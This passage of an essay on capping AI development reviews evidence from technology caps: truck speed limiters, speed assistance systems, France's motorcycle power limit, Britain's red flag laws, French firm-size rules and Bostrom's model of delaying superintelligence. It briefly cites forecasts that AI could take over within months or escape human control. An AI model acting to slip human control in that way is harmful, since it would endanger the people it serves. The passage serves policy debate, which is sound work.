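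Lifland agrees with much of Amodei's plan, including the outside tests, the evaluators and the waiting period, but doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks learning to make superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international deal is necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

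The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He imagines someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's September essay, he compared the proposal to slowing to 50 km/h when the only safe course was to stop. The 14-day wait made him revise the 50 to 85. If AI needs six more generations to get beyond human control, he calculates, Anthropic's waits would delay this by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers even this too hopeful, since it assumes that research stops during each wait.

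Häggström also rejects the idea that Anthropic need not adopt longer waits until its competitors accept them. A company on course to destroy the world, he argues, should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do. This is persuasive if one company's restraint would delay the disaster. But if its rivals carry on, the gain could be small, and the most cautious lab would lose its influence over the rest. Amodei relies on that influence, saying that Anthropic leads a "race to the top" in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that a leading lab also draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence, and Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field.

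The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. On that timetable, a law that took Congress a year to pass might come too late.

Whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead over China depends partly on what that lead consists of. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, which matters more than its lead of a few months in research. As AI takes over more of the research, compute increasingly determines how many AI researchers a country can run and how fast they work. A country so far ahead in compute could slow down for a time and speed up again later. Parrack acknowledges that this could fail if export controls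 on chips broke down, or if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't. Lifland and colleagues point out that slowing American labs would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. These arguments may justify the year or two that Amodei wants. They support the many years that Lifland thinks necessary much less strongly, since China would have that long to build or buy the chips it lacks.

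## Do caps make a technology safer?

Nobody collected the accident figures that would show whether the red flag laws saved lives. Speed limiters on trucks offer a much better test. Australia began requiring them on new heavy vehicles in 1990, the European Union required them under a 1992 directive, and Ontario and Quebec have required them on most large trucks since 2009 (Plonka, Byrne and colleagues, *Evaluation of Ontario's Speed Limiter Program for Large Trucks*, 2018). Limiters seem to prevent some serious crashes, but there is less evidence than one might expect for a device on so many trucks.

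### Why speed kills

A vehicle's kinetic energy and braking distance both rise with the square of its speed, so both are about 11 percent greater at 100 km/h than at 95. Suppose two cars are travelling side by side at 95 and 100 km/h when a tree falls across the road. Both drivers take a second to react, then slow by 7 metres per second every second. The slower car stops after about 76 metres, where the faster one is still moving at 35 km/h.

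Higher speed therefore makes a crash both more likely and more severe. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, combined the two effects in a formula that road safety researchers still use:

fatal crashes after = fatal crashes before × (V₁ / V₀)⁴

When the mean speed of traffic changes from V₀ to V₁, the number of crashes that injure someone is multiplied by (V₁/V₀)². The share of those crashes that kill is also multiplied by (V₁/V₀)², so the number of fatal crashes changes with the fourth power of speed.

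If mean speed falls from 100 to 95 km/h, the ratio of new to old speed is 0.95. Its fourth power is about 0.81, so the model predicts about 19 percent fewer fatal crashes. The lower speed adds about three minutes to a 100-kilometre trip.

More recent data suggest an even stronger effect. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of changes in speed limits and enforcement from 13 countries. Its best estimates of the exponent were 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes. The paper also tested an exponential model, which multiplies the old number by e^(β(V₁ − V₀)), with β at 0.08 for deaths and 0.06 for injury crashes. Slowing traffic from 90 to 60 km/h has the same proportional effect as slowing it from 30 to 20 in the power model, but a far larger one in the exponential model, because speed falls by 30 km/h instead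 of 10.

| Predicted effect of a fall from 100 to 95 km/h | Fatal crashes or deaths | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's exponents | 19% fewer fatal crashes | 10% fewer |
| Power model, 2019 exponents | 25% fewer deaths | 18% fewer |
| Exponential model, 2019 | 33% fewer deaths | 26% fewer |

Part of the increase comes from counting deaths instead of fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. The 2019 figures for deaths are based on only 18 estimates, and are most reliable for traffic that averages 95 km/h or less. But both models fit the data closely, and Elvik and colleagues found no sign that better cars have weakened the link. They suspect better cars have strengthened it. A driver with modern stability control might just avoid a crash at 50 km/h but not at 55, whereas an older car would have crashed at either speed.

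These formulas use the average speed of all traffic. A truck limiter slows only trucks that would otherwise exceed its setting, so it is unlikely to cut road deaths by a fifth.

### What limiters did to truck crashes

The largest study compared American trucking companies that had chosen to use limiters with companies that hadn't. Hanowski, Bergoffen and colleagues (2012) conducted it, as *Research on the Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations*, for the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates truck safety. They analysed 2007 to 2009 crash records from 20 companies, covering 138,075 truck-years (one truck in service for one year) and 15,866 crashes. Staff who didn't know which companies used limiters read the files and picked out crashes that a limiter might have prevented or made less severe. These had to be on fast roads, of a relevant type, such as a truck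 running into the vehicle ahead, and without another obvious cause such as bad weather. About 15 percent of the crashes met these criteria.

Averaged across companies, trucks with limiters had 1.6 of these crashes per 100 truck-years, and trucks without them had 2.9. In a regression that adjusted for differences between companies, the rate without limiters was 1.94 times the rate with them. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 3.49, which is compatible with either a slight difference or a more than threefold one. The large number of trucks is a little misleading, because at most seven of the companies did not use limiters.

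Selection bias may affect this comparison. Careful companies probably adopt limiters first, and they may also hire better drivers and maintain their brakes, so their trucks would crash less even without limiters. Hanowski and colleagues argue that if good management were the real cause, the companies with limiters should have had fewer crashes of every kind. But the overall crash rate was 11.2 per 100 truck-years with limiters and 9.1 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

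This check doesn't rule out differences in where the trucks drove. The researchers lacked mileage data, so a truck that spent the year on interstates counted the same as one making deliveries around a city. If the companies without limiters did more long-distance driving, they would have had more high-speed crashes without necessarily having more crashes in total, which is the pattern in the data. The study also found no reduction in crashes overall.

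A mandate avoids part of the selection problem, because careless companies have to use limiters too. Ontario requires limiters that hold large trucks to 105 km/h. Plonka and colleagues, who worked for the province's transport ministry, compared police reports from 2006–2008 with those from 2010–2012. They calculated how many of the drivers whom police recorded as doing something wrong in a crash had been speeding. On roads with a 100 km/h limit, the share fell from 1.1 percent of truck drivers (46 of 4,320) to 0.3 percent (11 of 3,817). Among other drivers, it fell from 3.7 to 2.6 percent. After allowing for that decline, the truck drivers' share fell by a further 61 percent.

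That is a large relative drop, but it amounts to 35 fewer speeding truck drivers in three years. On roads with an 80 km/h limit, which a truck capped at 105 km/h can still exceed by 25, the share of speeding truck drivers fell almost as steeply, from 1.37 to 0.56 percent. Plonka and colleagues rightly took this as evidence that drivers weren't speeding on slower roads to make up lost time, but it also suggests that something besides the limiter was slowing truck drivers down.

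The limiters did make trucks slower. In the winter of 2015–2016, officers measured the speed of 1,139 trucks on Ontario's motorways and found only about a fifth going faster than 105 km/h, even though some drivers had tampered with their limiters. Among large buses, which weren't required to have limiters, 92 percent were going faster than that.

In Europe the effect on crashes is harder to see. Transport & Mobility Leuven's *Evaluation study on Speed Limitation Devices* (2013), written for the European Commission, plotted fatal crashes involving heavy vehicles, per kilometre driven, from 1995 onwards. The risk fell steadily, with no visible change when the EU extended its limiter rule to lighter trucks and buses in the mid-2000s. The study also modelled the effect, assuming that limiters cut trucks' average speed from 90 to 87 km/h on motorways where they may legally do 90. It applied a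 version of the power model to that change and estimated that limiters reduced fatal motorway crashes involving heavy vehicles by 9 percent across the EU, or about 50 a year.

These results are compatible. Only about 13 percent of fatal crashes involving heavy vehicles happen on motorways, so a 9 percent cut there is about 1 percent of the total, too little to show up in the trend. But the model can't confirm that limiters work, because the researchers assumed the fall in speed. When they assumed that trucks without limiters would go 5 km/h faster, the estimated cut rose from 9 to 21 percent.

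In Britain, the crash rate of heavy trucks with speed limiters fell by 26 percent between 1993, when they became mandatory, and 2005, according to Hanowski and colleagues. British officials credited limiters with a significant part of the fall but acknowledged that other things had changed too.

### Limiters that follow the speed limit

A fixed speed limiter doesn't prevent speeding on roads where the limit is below its setting. Hanowski and colleagues cite British data from 2007 in which very few heavy trucks exceeded the 60 mph motorway limit, but 82 percent exceeded the 50 mph limit on rural dual carriageways. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) uses a camera, a digital map or both to find the limit on each road. Passive systems only warn the driver, while active ones stop the driver from accelerating past the limit, so the cap changes from road to road.

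In British trials in the 2000s, researchers led by the University of Leeds lent 79 drivers cars with a speed-limiting system that they could override. The drivers sped less while it was on. But those most inclined to speed were also among the most likely to override it, so a voluntary system loses some of its effect on the drivers it could help most.

New York City has since run a larger trial on its own vehicles. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) compared 270 vehicles that had ISA with 270 similar vehicles that didn't, for 60 days before and after activation. For most of the trial, the system intervened only at 11 mph above the limit, and drivers could override it for 15 seconds at a time. In the first four months, drivers of the first 50 cars overrode it hundreds of times, according to Streetsblog NYC's *City Workers Drove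 Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023). Even so, the share of driving time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 64 percent. The city also fitted ISA to 130 vehicles with a history of speeding, with similar results.

The trial also offers a rare comparison between a cap and a well-policed speed limit. ISA cut severe speeding by about half on New York's 25 mph streets, where speed cameras already issue tickets at about the same threshold, and by 82 percent on 50 mph roads. Limiters therefore seem to help less, though still somewhat, where enforcement is already good.

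The gains were even larger in London, where new buses have had to carry active ISA since 2019. Yahoodik and colleagues report that the share of time in 20 mph zones that buses spent above the limit fell from 15 to 1 percent on one route and from 18 to 3 percent on another.

All these results concern speeding. Most figures for crashes are forecasts. A British estimate suggests that ISA could prevent up to a third of crashes on some roads. An EU project predicted 26 to 50 percent fewer deaths, depending on the country, if governments required ISA, and 19 to 28 percent fewer if they left it to the market. Actual crash counts are scarce. *New report provides road map for fleets to roll out anti-speeding tech* (March 2026), from IIHS, an American research body funded by insurers, described interviews with eight fleets that had used active ISA. One carrier reported 30 percent fewer preventable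 collisions. This is encouraging, but it is one company's figure, and the fleets had chosen to try the technology, so it has the same selection problem as the American truck study.

The EU has required some form of intelligent speed assistance (ISA) on all new cars since July 2024. The rule is much weaker than a cap. A manufacturer can satisfy it with a warning sound or a vibration, and if the system limits the car's speed instead, the driver can override it by pressing harder on the accelerator. The system must switch back on every time the car starts, however.

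ISA also has to detect the speed limit correctly. In British road tests by Thatcham Research, a vehicle safety organisation, systems misread up to one in four speed limit changes, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. Awan (2026) reports that the tests exposed gaps in how regulators approve these systems. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, used to check them on a single 100 km route. From 2026 it drives each model more than 2,000 km, according to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*. A truck limiter fixed at 90 km/h avoids these errors because it doesn't need to detect the local limit.

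### Do slower trucks cause crashes?

Many truck drivers think speed limiters are dangerous. US regulators proposed a national mandate in 2016 and later withdrew it. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents drivers who own their trucks, has led the opposition there. OOIDA's *Speed Limiters will Negatively Impact Safety* (2018) argues that a gap in speed between trucks and other traffic causes congestion and makes roads less safe. Drivers also say they sometimes need to accelerate to avoid a crash, for example when another vehicle is merging.

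Gene Michaud, an Ontario truck driver, took this argument to court after officers charged him in 2009 because his limiter was set at 109.4 km/h. He said the law put him in danger and so violated his right to security of the person under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. A justice of the peace acquitted him in 2012. A higher court reversed the acquittal in 2013 after admitting new evidence, including the American fleet study. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the law in 2015.

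The concern has some support in research. *Speed and road safety* (Elvik, 2014) found that a wider spread of speeds goes with more accidents, although researchers can't yet express the relationship mathematically. Transport & Mobility Leuven estimated that limiters had widened the spread of speeds in European traffic by 1 to 3 percent, which leads to more overtaking. It accepted that the benefit might therefore be smaller than its model suggested. Limiters can also make overtaking slow, because a truck doing 90 km/h gains about 17 metres a minute on one doing 89.

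Plonka and colleagues found almost no change in the share of trucks in crashes that were hit from behind after Ontario's mandate. On 100 km/h roads it was 10.0 percent before the law and 10.5 percent afterwards, while the figure for other vehicles rose from 18.6 to 21.3 percent. If slow trucks were a serious hazard, the share for trucks should have risen more. Overdrive's *Crash data before and after the Ontario province’s speed limiter mandate* points out that the ministry didn't look directly at many other kinds of encounter between trucks and cars. This criticism is fair, because a car that swerves around a slow truck and hits something else would not appear in these figures.

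American states provide a broader test, because some set lower speed limits for trucks than for cars. Plonka and colleagues describe a study of 15 years of data in which higher limits were associated with more deaths, but a difference between car and truck limits had no significant effect. A speed limit differs slightly from a limiter, since a driver can exceed the speed limit in an emergency. Still, the drivers' objection looks like a reason to expect a smaller benefit from limiters, not a net harm.

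OOIDA also proposes paying drivers by the hour as an alternative to limiters. Companies often pay by the mile, with little or nothing for hours spent waiting to load, so drivers speed to recover lost earnings. Hourly pay would remove much of the temptation and could work even on roads where a limiter has no effect, but regulators would find it harder to check than a setting in an engine's computer.

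### France's 100-horsepower motorcycles

France tried to make motorcycling safer by capping power instead of speed. From the mid-1980s it allowed no new motorcycle of more than 100 horsepower on its roads, however experienced the rider. The rule seemed sensible because manufacturers were selling faster motorcycles every year and many riders were dying. The European Commission later wanted a similar limit throughout the EU, but riders' groups campaigned against it and the European Parliament objected. A compromise in 1995 let each country decide whether to refuse motorcycles above 74 kilowatts (about 100 horsepower), and France kept its limit.

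Research gave the limit on motorcycle power little support. The Commission asked TNO, a Dutch research institute, to review the evidence, and TNO reported in 1997 that there was no scientific proof that more powerful motorcycles were more likely to crash. A later European project, the Motorcycle Accidents In Depth Study, compared the riders in 921 crashes in five countries, including France, with a similar number of riders who hadn't crashed. Large engines were no more common among the riders who had crashed. The study's findings aren't conclusive, because the motorcycle industry ran it and engine size is only a rough guide to power.

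Some evidence points the other way. In 2007 American insurance researchers reported that riders of "supersport" motorcycles, which are light road machines with engines built for racing, died at about four times the rate of riders of ordinary models. But supersport riders were also younger, and people who want to ride very fast tend to buy fast motorcycles, so the comparison may make power look more dangerous than it is. The truck studies may likewise overstate the benefit of limiters if the companies that use them are more careful to begin with.

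The cap was unlikely to achieve much, partly because halving a motorcycle's power reduces its top speed by only about 21 percent. At high speed, the engine works mainly against air resistance, and the power this takes rises with the cube of speed. A 200-horsepower motorcycle that could reach 300 km/h would still reach nearly 240 with half the power, on roads where the highest legal speed is 130. It would also accelerate very hard. A 200-kilogram motorcycle with 100 horsepower has about 370 kilowatts per tonne, well above the 276 at which South Australia requires a special licence for a car.

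Most of the crashes in the European project happened at fairly low speeds, often below 50 km/h, and in about half of them the main cause was a mistake by the other driver. A limit of 100 horsepower does not protect a rider who is doing 45 km/h when a car turns across the road.

France's cap on motorcycle power ended in 2016, when new EU rules stopped the country from refusing more powerful machines. France then allowed full-power motorcycles if they had anti-lock brakes. There is no good evidence that the cap saved lives in the roughly thirty years it lasted.

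Speed causes harm more directly than power does. Every extra kilometre per hour lengthens the stopping distance and adds energy to a crash, whoever is driving. Extra power does this only when a rider uses it to go faster, and a 100-horsepower motorcycle can already reach fatal speeds. A power cap could still work if it were low enough to limit speed in practice, as it is on a small moped, but it would then rule out most motorcycles.

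Even a cap on speed helps only if it is low enough to change what people do. In a computer simulation of Ontario's traffic cited by Plonka and colleagues, limiting trucks to 105 km/h made uncongested roads safer, but limiting them to 110 had a negligible effect. No top speed is safe everywhere, and a limiter set at 105 km/h would not slow a truck that takes an icy bend at 70. A large American study described by Hanowski and colleagues listed travelling too fast for the conditions as a factor in 23 percent of truck crashes, and nearly all of those trucks were below the posted limit.

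## What caps cost in innovation

A cap low enough to slow people down can also stop engineers from building something better. The usual example is the British car industry. In the strong version of the story, Britain led the world in steam engines and railways and should have led in cars too, but lost its chance because of the red flag laws. Marsden quotes a writer who thinks the 1865 Act "effectively stopped innovation in powered road transport in Britain" for more than 25 years.

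### Edward Butler's tricycle

Britain took up the car late. *The Birth of a Giant, 1862–93* (Nicholson, 1982) reports that around 1890 cars were running in unprecedented numbers in France and Germany, and hardly anyone in Britain had noticed. Autocar estimates that as late as 1895 Britain had perhaps six cars and no manufacturer of its own.

In *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, the economic historian James Foreman-Peck partly blames the laws. Entrepreneurs have little reason to develop a machine for a market that the law has nearly closed, and by the time the market opens, foreign firms are ahead. France had good roads and no such restrictions, and around 1900 it had the strongest demand for cars in the world.

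The experience of Edward Butler, an English engineer, fits this explanation well. He filed a provisional patent for a petrol tricycle in 1884, a year before Benz built his first car. A fire engine works built the prototype in 1887–88 (Jonckheere 2020, *Edward Butler*). It had electric ignition, when most cars still used a heated tube, and a spray carburettor years before Wilhelm Maybach's better-known one. It had no clutch, so the driver had to raise the back wheel off the ground to start.

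Somebody had told Butler's backer, Theodore Allingham, that the speed limits covered only steam vehicles. When Allingham learned that they covered petrol vehicles too, he withdrew his money, according to Michael Edwards, a historian of early tricycles who commented on Jonckheere's article. This is close to a direct test of the law's effect, since Allingham was willing to invest only while he thought the tricycle was exempt. But trials at about the same time showed that the machine needed more work, which gave him a second reason to leave. Butler blamed the authorities, writing in 1890 that they did not want his tricycle on the roads and that he had "abandoned in consequence any further development of it", as Grace's Guide quotes him.

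Charles Crowden, who had managed the works that built the prototype, went further in a newspaper interview in 1899. Without the law, he said, "we should have made English cars long before the French or Germans". By then Crowden was making cars and claimed to have helped invent the tricycle, so he may have overrated it.

### The boom of 1896

Promoters rushed to form motor companies as soon as reform looked likely. Lawson registered his British Motor Syndicate in November 1895, and the Daimler Motor Company followed two months later. In May 1896, three months before the new Act received royal assent, Lawson floated the Great Horseless Carriage Company with a capital of £750,000. The timing of so many ventures suggests that the law made a difference.

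But 1896 was also the height of a boom in bicycle shares, and investors didn't always distinguish between cycle and motor companies. Some of the money would probably have gone into any company that made vehicles. One of Lawson's cycle companies became the Beeston Cycle Company in 1896, and its owners decided in late 1897 to split it into a cycle business and a motor business, according to *The Nineteenth Century UK Bicycle/Infant Motor Industry Investment 'Bubbles'*. British car production began in Coventry, which was already the centre of British cycle making, as Thoms and Donnelly describe in *The Coventry Motor-Car Industry*.

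A lot of it went into patents. John Scott Montagu, an early motorist and MP, told the Automobile Club in February 1900 that the patents of Lawson's company were "of little or no value". According to the Veteran Car Run, Montagu thought unsound finance and a lack of practical motorists on company boards were holding the industry back. These problems outlasted the requirement for a walking attendant by several years. Lawson bought the rights to Butler's tricycle in November 1896, when people could at last drive it at a useful speed. By then other makers had better cars, and Lawson never put the tricycle into production.

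### Twenty years with no petrol car

The figure of 25 years is much too high. For the first twenty years of the 1865 Act there were no petrol cars anywhere, so in that time the Act can only have held back light steam carriages.

Steam carriages had already had a chance to succeed. In 1833 Hancock ran a steam omnibus between the City of London and Paddington, but only for a few months. Foreman-Peck describes the early carriages as heavy and hard to manoeuvre. Hostile turnpike trusts also made their failure more likely, but the carriages didn't return even after the 1861 Act removed the discriminatory tolls. That August, investors could buy shares in a new £30,000 company formed to sell engines under one of James Boydell's patents. But Nicholson writes that the promoters who had done most to win the Act gained least from it.

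Only heavy steam vehicles multiplied, and the 1865 Act did not wipe them out. Perhaps 8,000 traction engines were taking threshing machines around British roads in the 1890s. Light steam cars became practical only at the end of the century, when makers could combine liquid fuel with stronger metals and rubber tyres. Britain therefore probably lost little before the mid-1880s, although nobody knows what engineers might have tried if it had been legal to drive faster than walking pace.

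### Late starters without a flag

That leaves about ten years, from Benz's first car to the 1896 Act. Germany is a useful comparison because Germans invented the petrol car and had no national law like Britain's, but German industry was slow to adopt the car. Foreman-Peck reports that German authorities thought the railways already provided adequate transport. He counted far fewer new car makers in Germany than in Britain, and Germany was still behind in 1913, according to Grace's Guide's *1913 Automotive Facts and Figures*.

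| | New car makers, 1895–1904 | Motor vehicles built in 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 630 | about 400,000 |
| France | 322 | 45,000 |
| Britain | 334 | 34,000 |
| Germany | 94 | 23,000 |

The United States also started late, though it had hardly any restrictions on cars. By 1902 only four states had special rules for them, and none of the four set a limit below 15 mph on the open road (Flink, 2010, *The Car Culture*). FRED's *Automobile Registrations, Passenger Cars, Total for United States* lists just 4 cars in the whole country in 1895 and 16 in 1896. These figures must be estimates, since no state required registration until 1901, but they suggest that Americans had no more cars than the British did. In January 1899 a New York Times reporter still thought the country was "far behind the European countries" (quoted by Longreads).

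In 1875 Wisconsin's legislature offered $10,000 for a "cheap and practical substitute" for horses on roads and farms, and three years later two steam engines raced for the prize. The winner, the *Oshkosh*, covered 201 miles at an average of 6 mph, according to Farm Collector. Officials doubted that it was practical and paid only half the prize, part of which went to the losing crew. One of its builders later made perhaps six more. Petrol cars reached the state only around 1899, according to the Wisconsin Historical Society. A large prize and roads without a flag law didn't produce a car industry in Wisconsin in the 1870s, so the absence of one in Britain can't be blamed on the flag law.

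American makers then caught up very fast. In 1900 they built 4,192 cars, of which only 936 had petrol engines. By 1904 they were building 21,692, almost all petrol, against about 16,900 in France. They had largely given up steam and copied European designs. As late as 1905 Henry Ford took a part from a crashed French car to find out why its steel was so strong and light. Cain's *Motor-vehicle factory sales, by vehicle type* shows that American factory sales of passenger cars rose from 24,200 that year to 181,000 in 1910. Sales grew this much even though most states had speed limits of 20 to 25 mph by 1910. Few people could safely have driven faster on the narrow dirt roads of the time, so those limits did little to hold the industry back.

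Britain also caught up, though less dramatically. Slightly more firms entered car making there than in France in the decade to 1904. Ville (1990), in *The Motor Vehicle Industry*, sees "steady progress" in British motor engineering and doubts that it was technologically backward. Ford was the largest producer in Britain in 1913, assembling 6,139 cars from American kits. Its advantage was mass production, which it developed long after the 1896 Act, so the red flag laws can hardly explain that advantage.

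The cap did hold back British car makers somewhat after 1896. French makers tested their cars in long races on public roads, and the average speed of the finishers rose from about 12 mph in June 1895 to 31 mph in March 1900. The courses differed, but the improvement was clearly large. British makers couldn't legally do the same under a limit of 14 mph or less, and Foreman-Peck suspects that this continued to slow their progress.

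### Electric light, for comparison

Britain was also slow to adopt electricity, and people have long blamed the Lighting Act of 1882, which put local authorities in charge of regulating supply. Electrification began in earnest after Parliament amended the act in 1888. Foreman-Peck mentions the 1882 legislation as a similar case of an industry held back by law.

Kennedy and Delargy (2025), in *The False Start*, accept that the Act discouraged investment, but they consider a crash that the electrical industry brought on itself the main cause of Britain's lag. They studied the companies that raised money for electricity on British stock exchanges. In 1882 investors put £2.2 million in cash into 39 electrical ventures, far more than in any other country. That August the leading company, Anglo-American Brush, handed its cash to its shareholders and directors. In December it revealed bank loans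 and demanded more money from shareholders to repay them. Its shares collapsed, and other electrical firms lost access to the financial markets.

The dates show the same sequence as in the car story: a restrictive law, years of stagnation and a recovery when Parliament relented. That sequence alone proves little in either case. But the electrical industry also shows how lost years can do lasting damage. British engineering firms had stayed small and unprofitable through the 1880s, so the country had few capable equipment makers when demand returned, and electrification was slow and expensive.

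British car makers recovered better, with the help of the cycle trade and foreign designs. *The growth of motor traffic*, part of the Buchanan Report (1963), a British government study of traffic in towns, says that the red flag laws kept the car from taking root "for a few years". That seems about right, since Allingham withdrew around 1888, so the laws may have delayed one promising machine by as much as eight years and the industry as a whole probably by less. The delay was a real loss, but a much smaller one than losing an industry.

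### Engines for boats and very small cars

The Locomotive Acts reduced the reward for using Butler's engine in road vehicles, but they didn't cover boats. A company called Clark, Chapman built a series of his engines under licence, mainly for boats.

Japan's small-car class shows the same effect on a much larger scale. The government created the class, called *kei* ("light") cars, in 1949. Owners pay lower taxes, and in many areas they don't have to prove they have a parking space, as buyers of larger cars do. In return, the cars must stay within limits on engine size and dimensions. The engine limit rose from 360 cc in the 1950s to 550 cc in 1976 and 660 cc in 1990. Today a kei car may be at most 3.4 metres long, 1.48 metres wide and 2 metres high. Manufacturers also agreed among themselves not to exceed 64 horsepower.

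These rules cover one class of car, and anyone in Japan can buy a bigger one. Within the class the limits are absolute, and engineers have put great effort into whatever the limits leave free. The height limit is generous, so they made the cars tall, with upright seats and room for a bicycle. To get more power from small engines, they added turbochargers and ran the engines very fast. In 1989 Mitsubishi put five valves in each cylinder of a 548 cc engine. A 660 cc engine that produces 64 horsepower gives about 97 horsepower per litre, as much as many sports cars of the time.

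Kei cars now make up more than a third of Japan's new car sales, so it is hard to call them a failure of innovation. But the limits made engineers very good at solving a problem that exists mostly in Japan. Few other countries have a reason to want a car of exactly those dimensions, and manufacturers export very few of them.

A cap on training compute would probably redirect AI research in a similar way, towards getting more ability out of each operation, as Scher and colleagues expect.

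### French firms with 49 employees

The British and Japanese cases have no control group. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen use a threshold in French labour law that comes closer to providing one. When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it has to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. A firm with 49 employees has none of these obligations, and unusually many French firms stay just below 50.

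A successful invention usually makes a firm grow, so a firm just below the 50-employee threshold has less reason to invent. Suppose a firm earns a profit of 1 on each of nine products, and a tenth would take it past 50 employees. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules cost as much as a 2.6 percent tax on profit. With ten products the firm would keep 10 × 0.974 = 9.74, so the tenth adds 0.74 instead of 1. The reward for this invention falls by 26 percent, because crossing the threshold makes the firm pay the tax on the other nine products too. For a firm already past the threshold, the reward falls by only 2.6 percent.

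Data on French firms fit this reasoning. The share of firms that innovate, as measured by patents, drops sharply just below 50 employees. Other differences between firms of different sizes could explain the drop, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at how firms responded when foreign demand for their products rose for reasons outside their control. Firms generally innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

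The researchers then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules reduce innovation by about 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The welfare loss is equivalent to at least 2.2 percent of consumption. Most of it comes from firms innovating less once they reach a certain size, rather than from firms staying small.

The rules reduced incremental patents but not radical ones. The example above suggests why. An invention that takes the firm from nine products to fourteen adds 4.64 after the tax instead of 5, a cut of only 7 percent. A firm that is going to cross the line anyway does best to cross it by a wide margin. The rules also shifted invention towards machines that save labour, as one would expect from a rule that makes hiring expensive.

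This is good evidence that a legal threshold changes what people invent, especially just below the threshold, but much weaker evidence of how large the loss from a capability cap would be. The 50-employee rule is a trigger threshold, so a firm with a good enough idea can pay the extra cost and carry on. A cap removes that option. After the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, for example, an aircraft maker couldn't pay to exceed the limit. Radical inventions survive the 50-employee rule, but a cap might affect them most, because they are the most likely to exceed it.

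The French rules also depend on the number of employees, not on what a product can do, and the model treats them purely as a cost. A full account of a capability cap would have to include any harm it prevents. Other research on labour law has produced mixed results. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of multinational firms that found the opposite pattern, in which stricter job protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation. They also cite studies that found such protection increased innovation.

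### What a delay to AI might cost

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the most explicit recent estimate of the harm from delaying AI, measured in lives instead of patents. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, each day of delay would mean some deaths it could have prevented. The 60-day wait that Gould and Bostock modelled would delay superintelligence by 126 days, during which about 21 million people would die. But AI could save all of them only if its cures reached everyone on its first day, and new medicines take years to test, as Kapoor and colleagues emphasise.

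Bostrom, a philosopher known for his earlier warnings about superintelligence, compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he assumes, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, which works out at about 1,400 years. If the alternative is never to build it, then building it at once increases life expectancy as long as

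(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

where P is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any P below about 97 percent.

That number depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent. The calculation also treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which few people would accept.

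Few supporters of caps want to wait forever, so Bostrom's model of timing matters more. In that model, waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer while people go on dying of other causes. From his assumptions one can work out when another year of waiting increases life expectancy. It does so if the year reduces P by more than

m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

where m₀ is today's annual death rate in the model (1 in 40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). If P is 20 percent, this comes to about 1.9 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year's delay would cut the risk from 20 to 18 percent should therefore favour the delay, even on assumptions that make waiting look very expensive. At a risk of 90 percent, a cut of about 0.2 points would be enough.

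Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. If the risk starts low, launching immediately is mostly best in his model. The best delay is longer if people care less about the distant future, and shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive in these results. He showed in 2003 that if future generations also count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

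In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who would stop AI development altogether, describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent". He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom does favour moving quickly in many cases, but only until developers have the capability. He then favours a brief pause before full deployment, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

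## How caps are evaded

A cap that is easy to evade does little for safety but still burdens those who obey it. People evade caps in four main ways. They tamper with a capped machine, as when a rider removes a moped's speed limiter. They substitute, getting the same ability in a way the cap doesn't cover. They reclassify, passing a machine off as one that complies. Or they relocate, taking the machine or the work to a place where the cap doesn't apply. Substitution is usually legal and relocation often is, so the police can do little about either.

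### Faster mopeds and e-bikes

Dutch light mopeds may go no faster than 25 km/h, and for years their riders didn't need a helmet. When researchers measured the mopeds' speeds in The Hague and two other towns in 2010, the average was 34 km/h and about a fifth were going faster than 40, according to SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute. Criminal proceedings began only if a moped reached 35 km/h on a test bench, so that was the effective limit for many riders.

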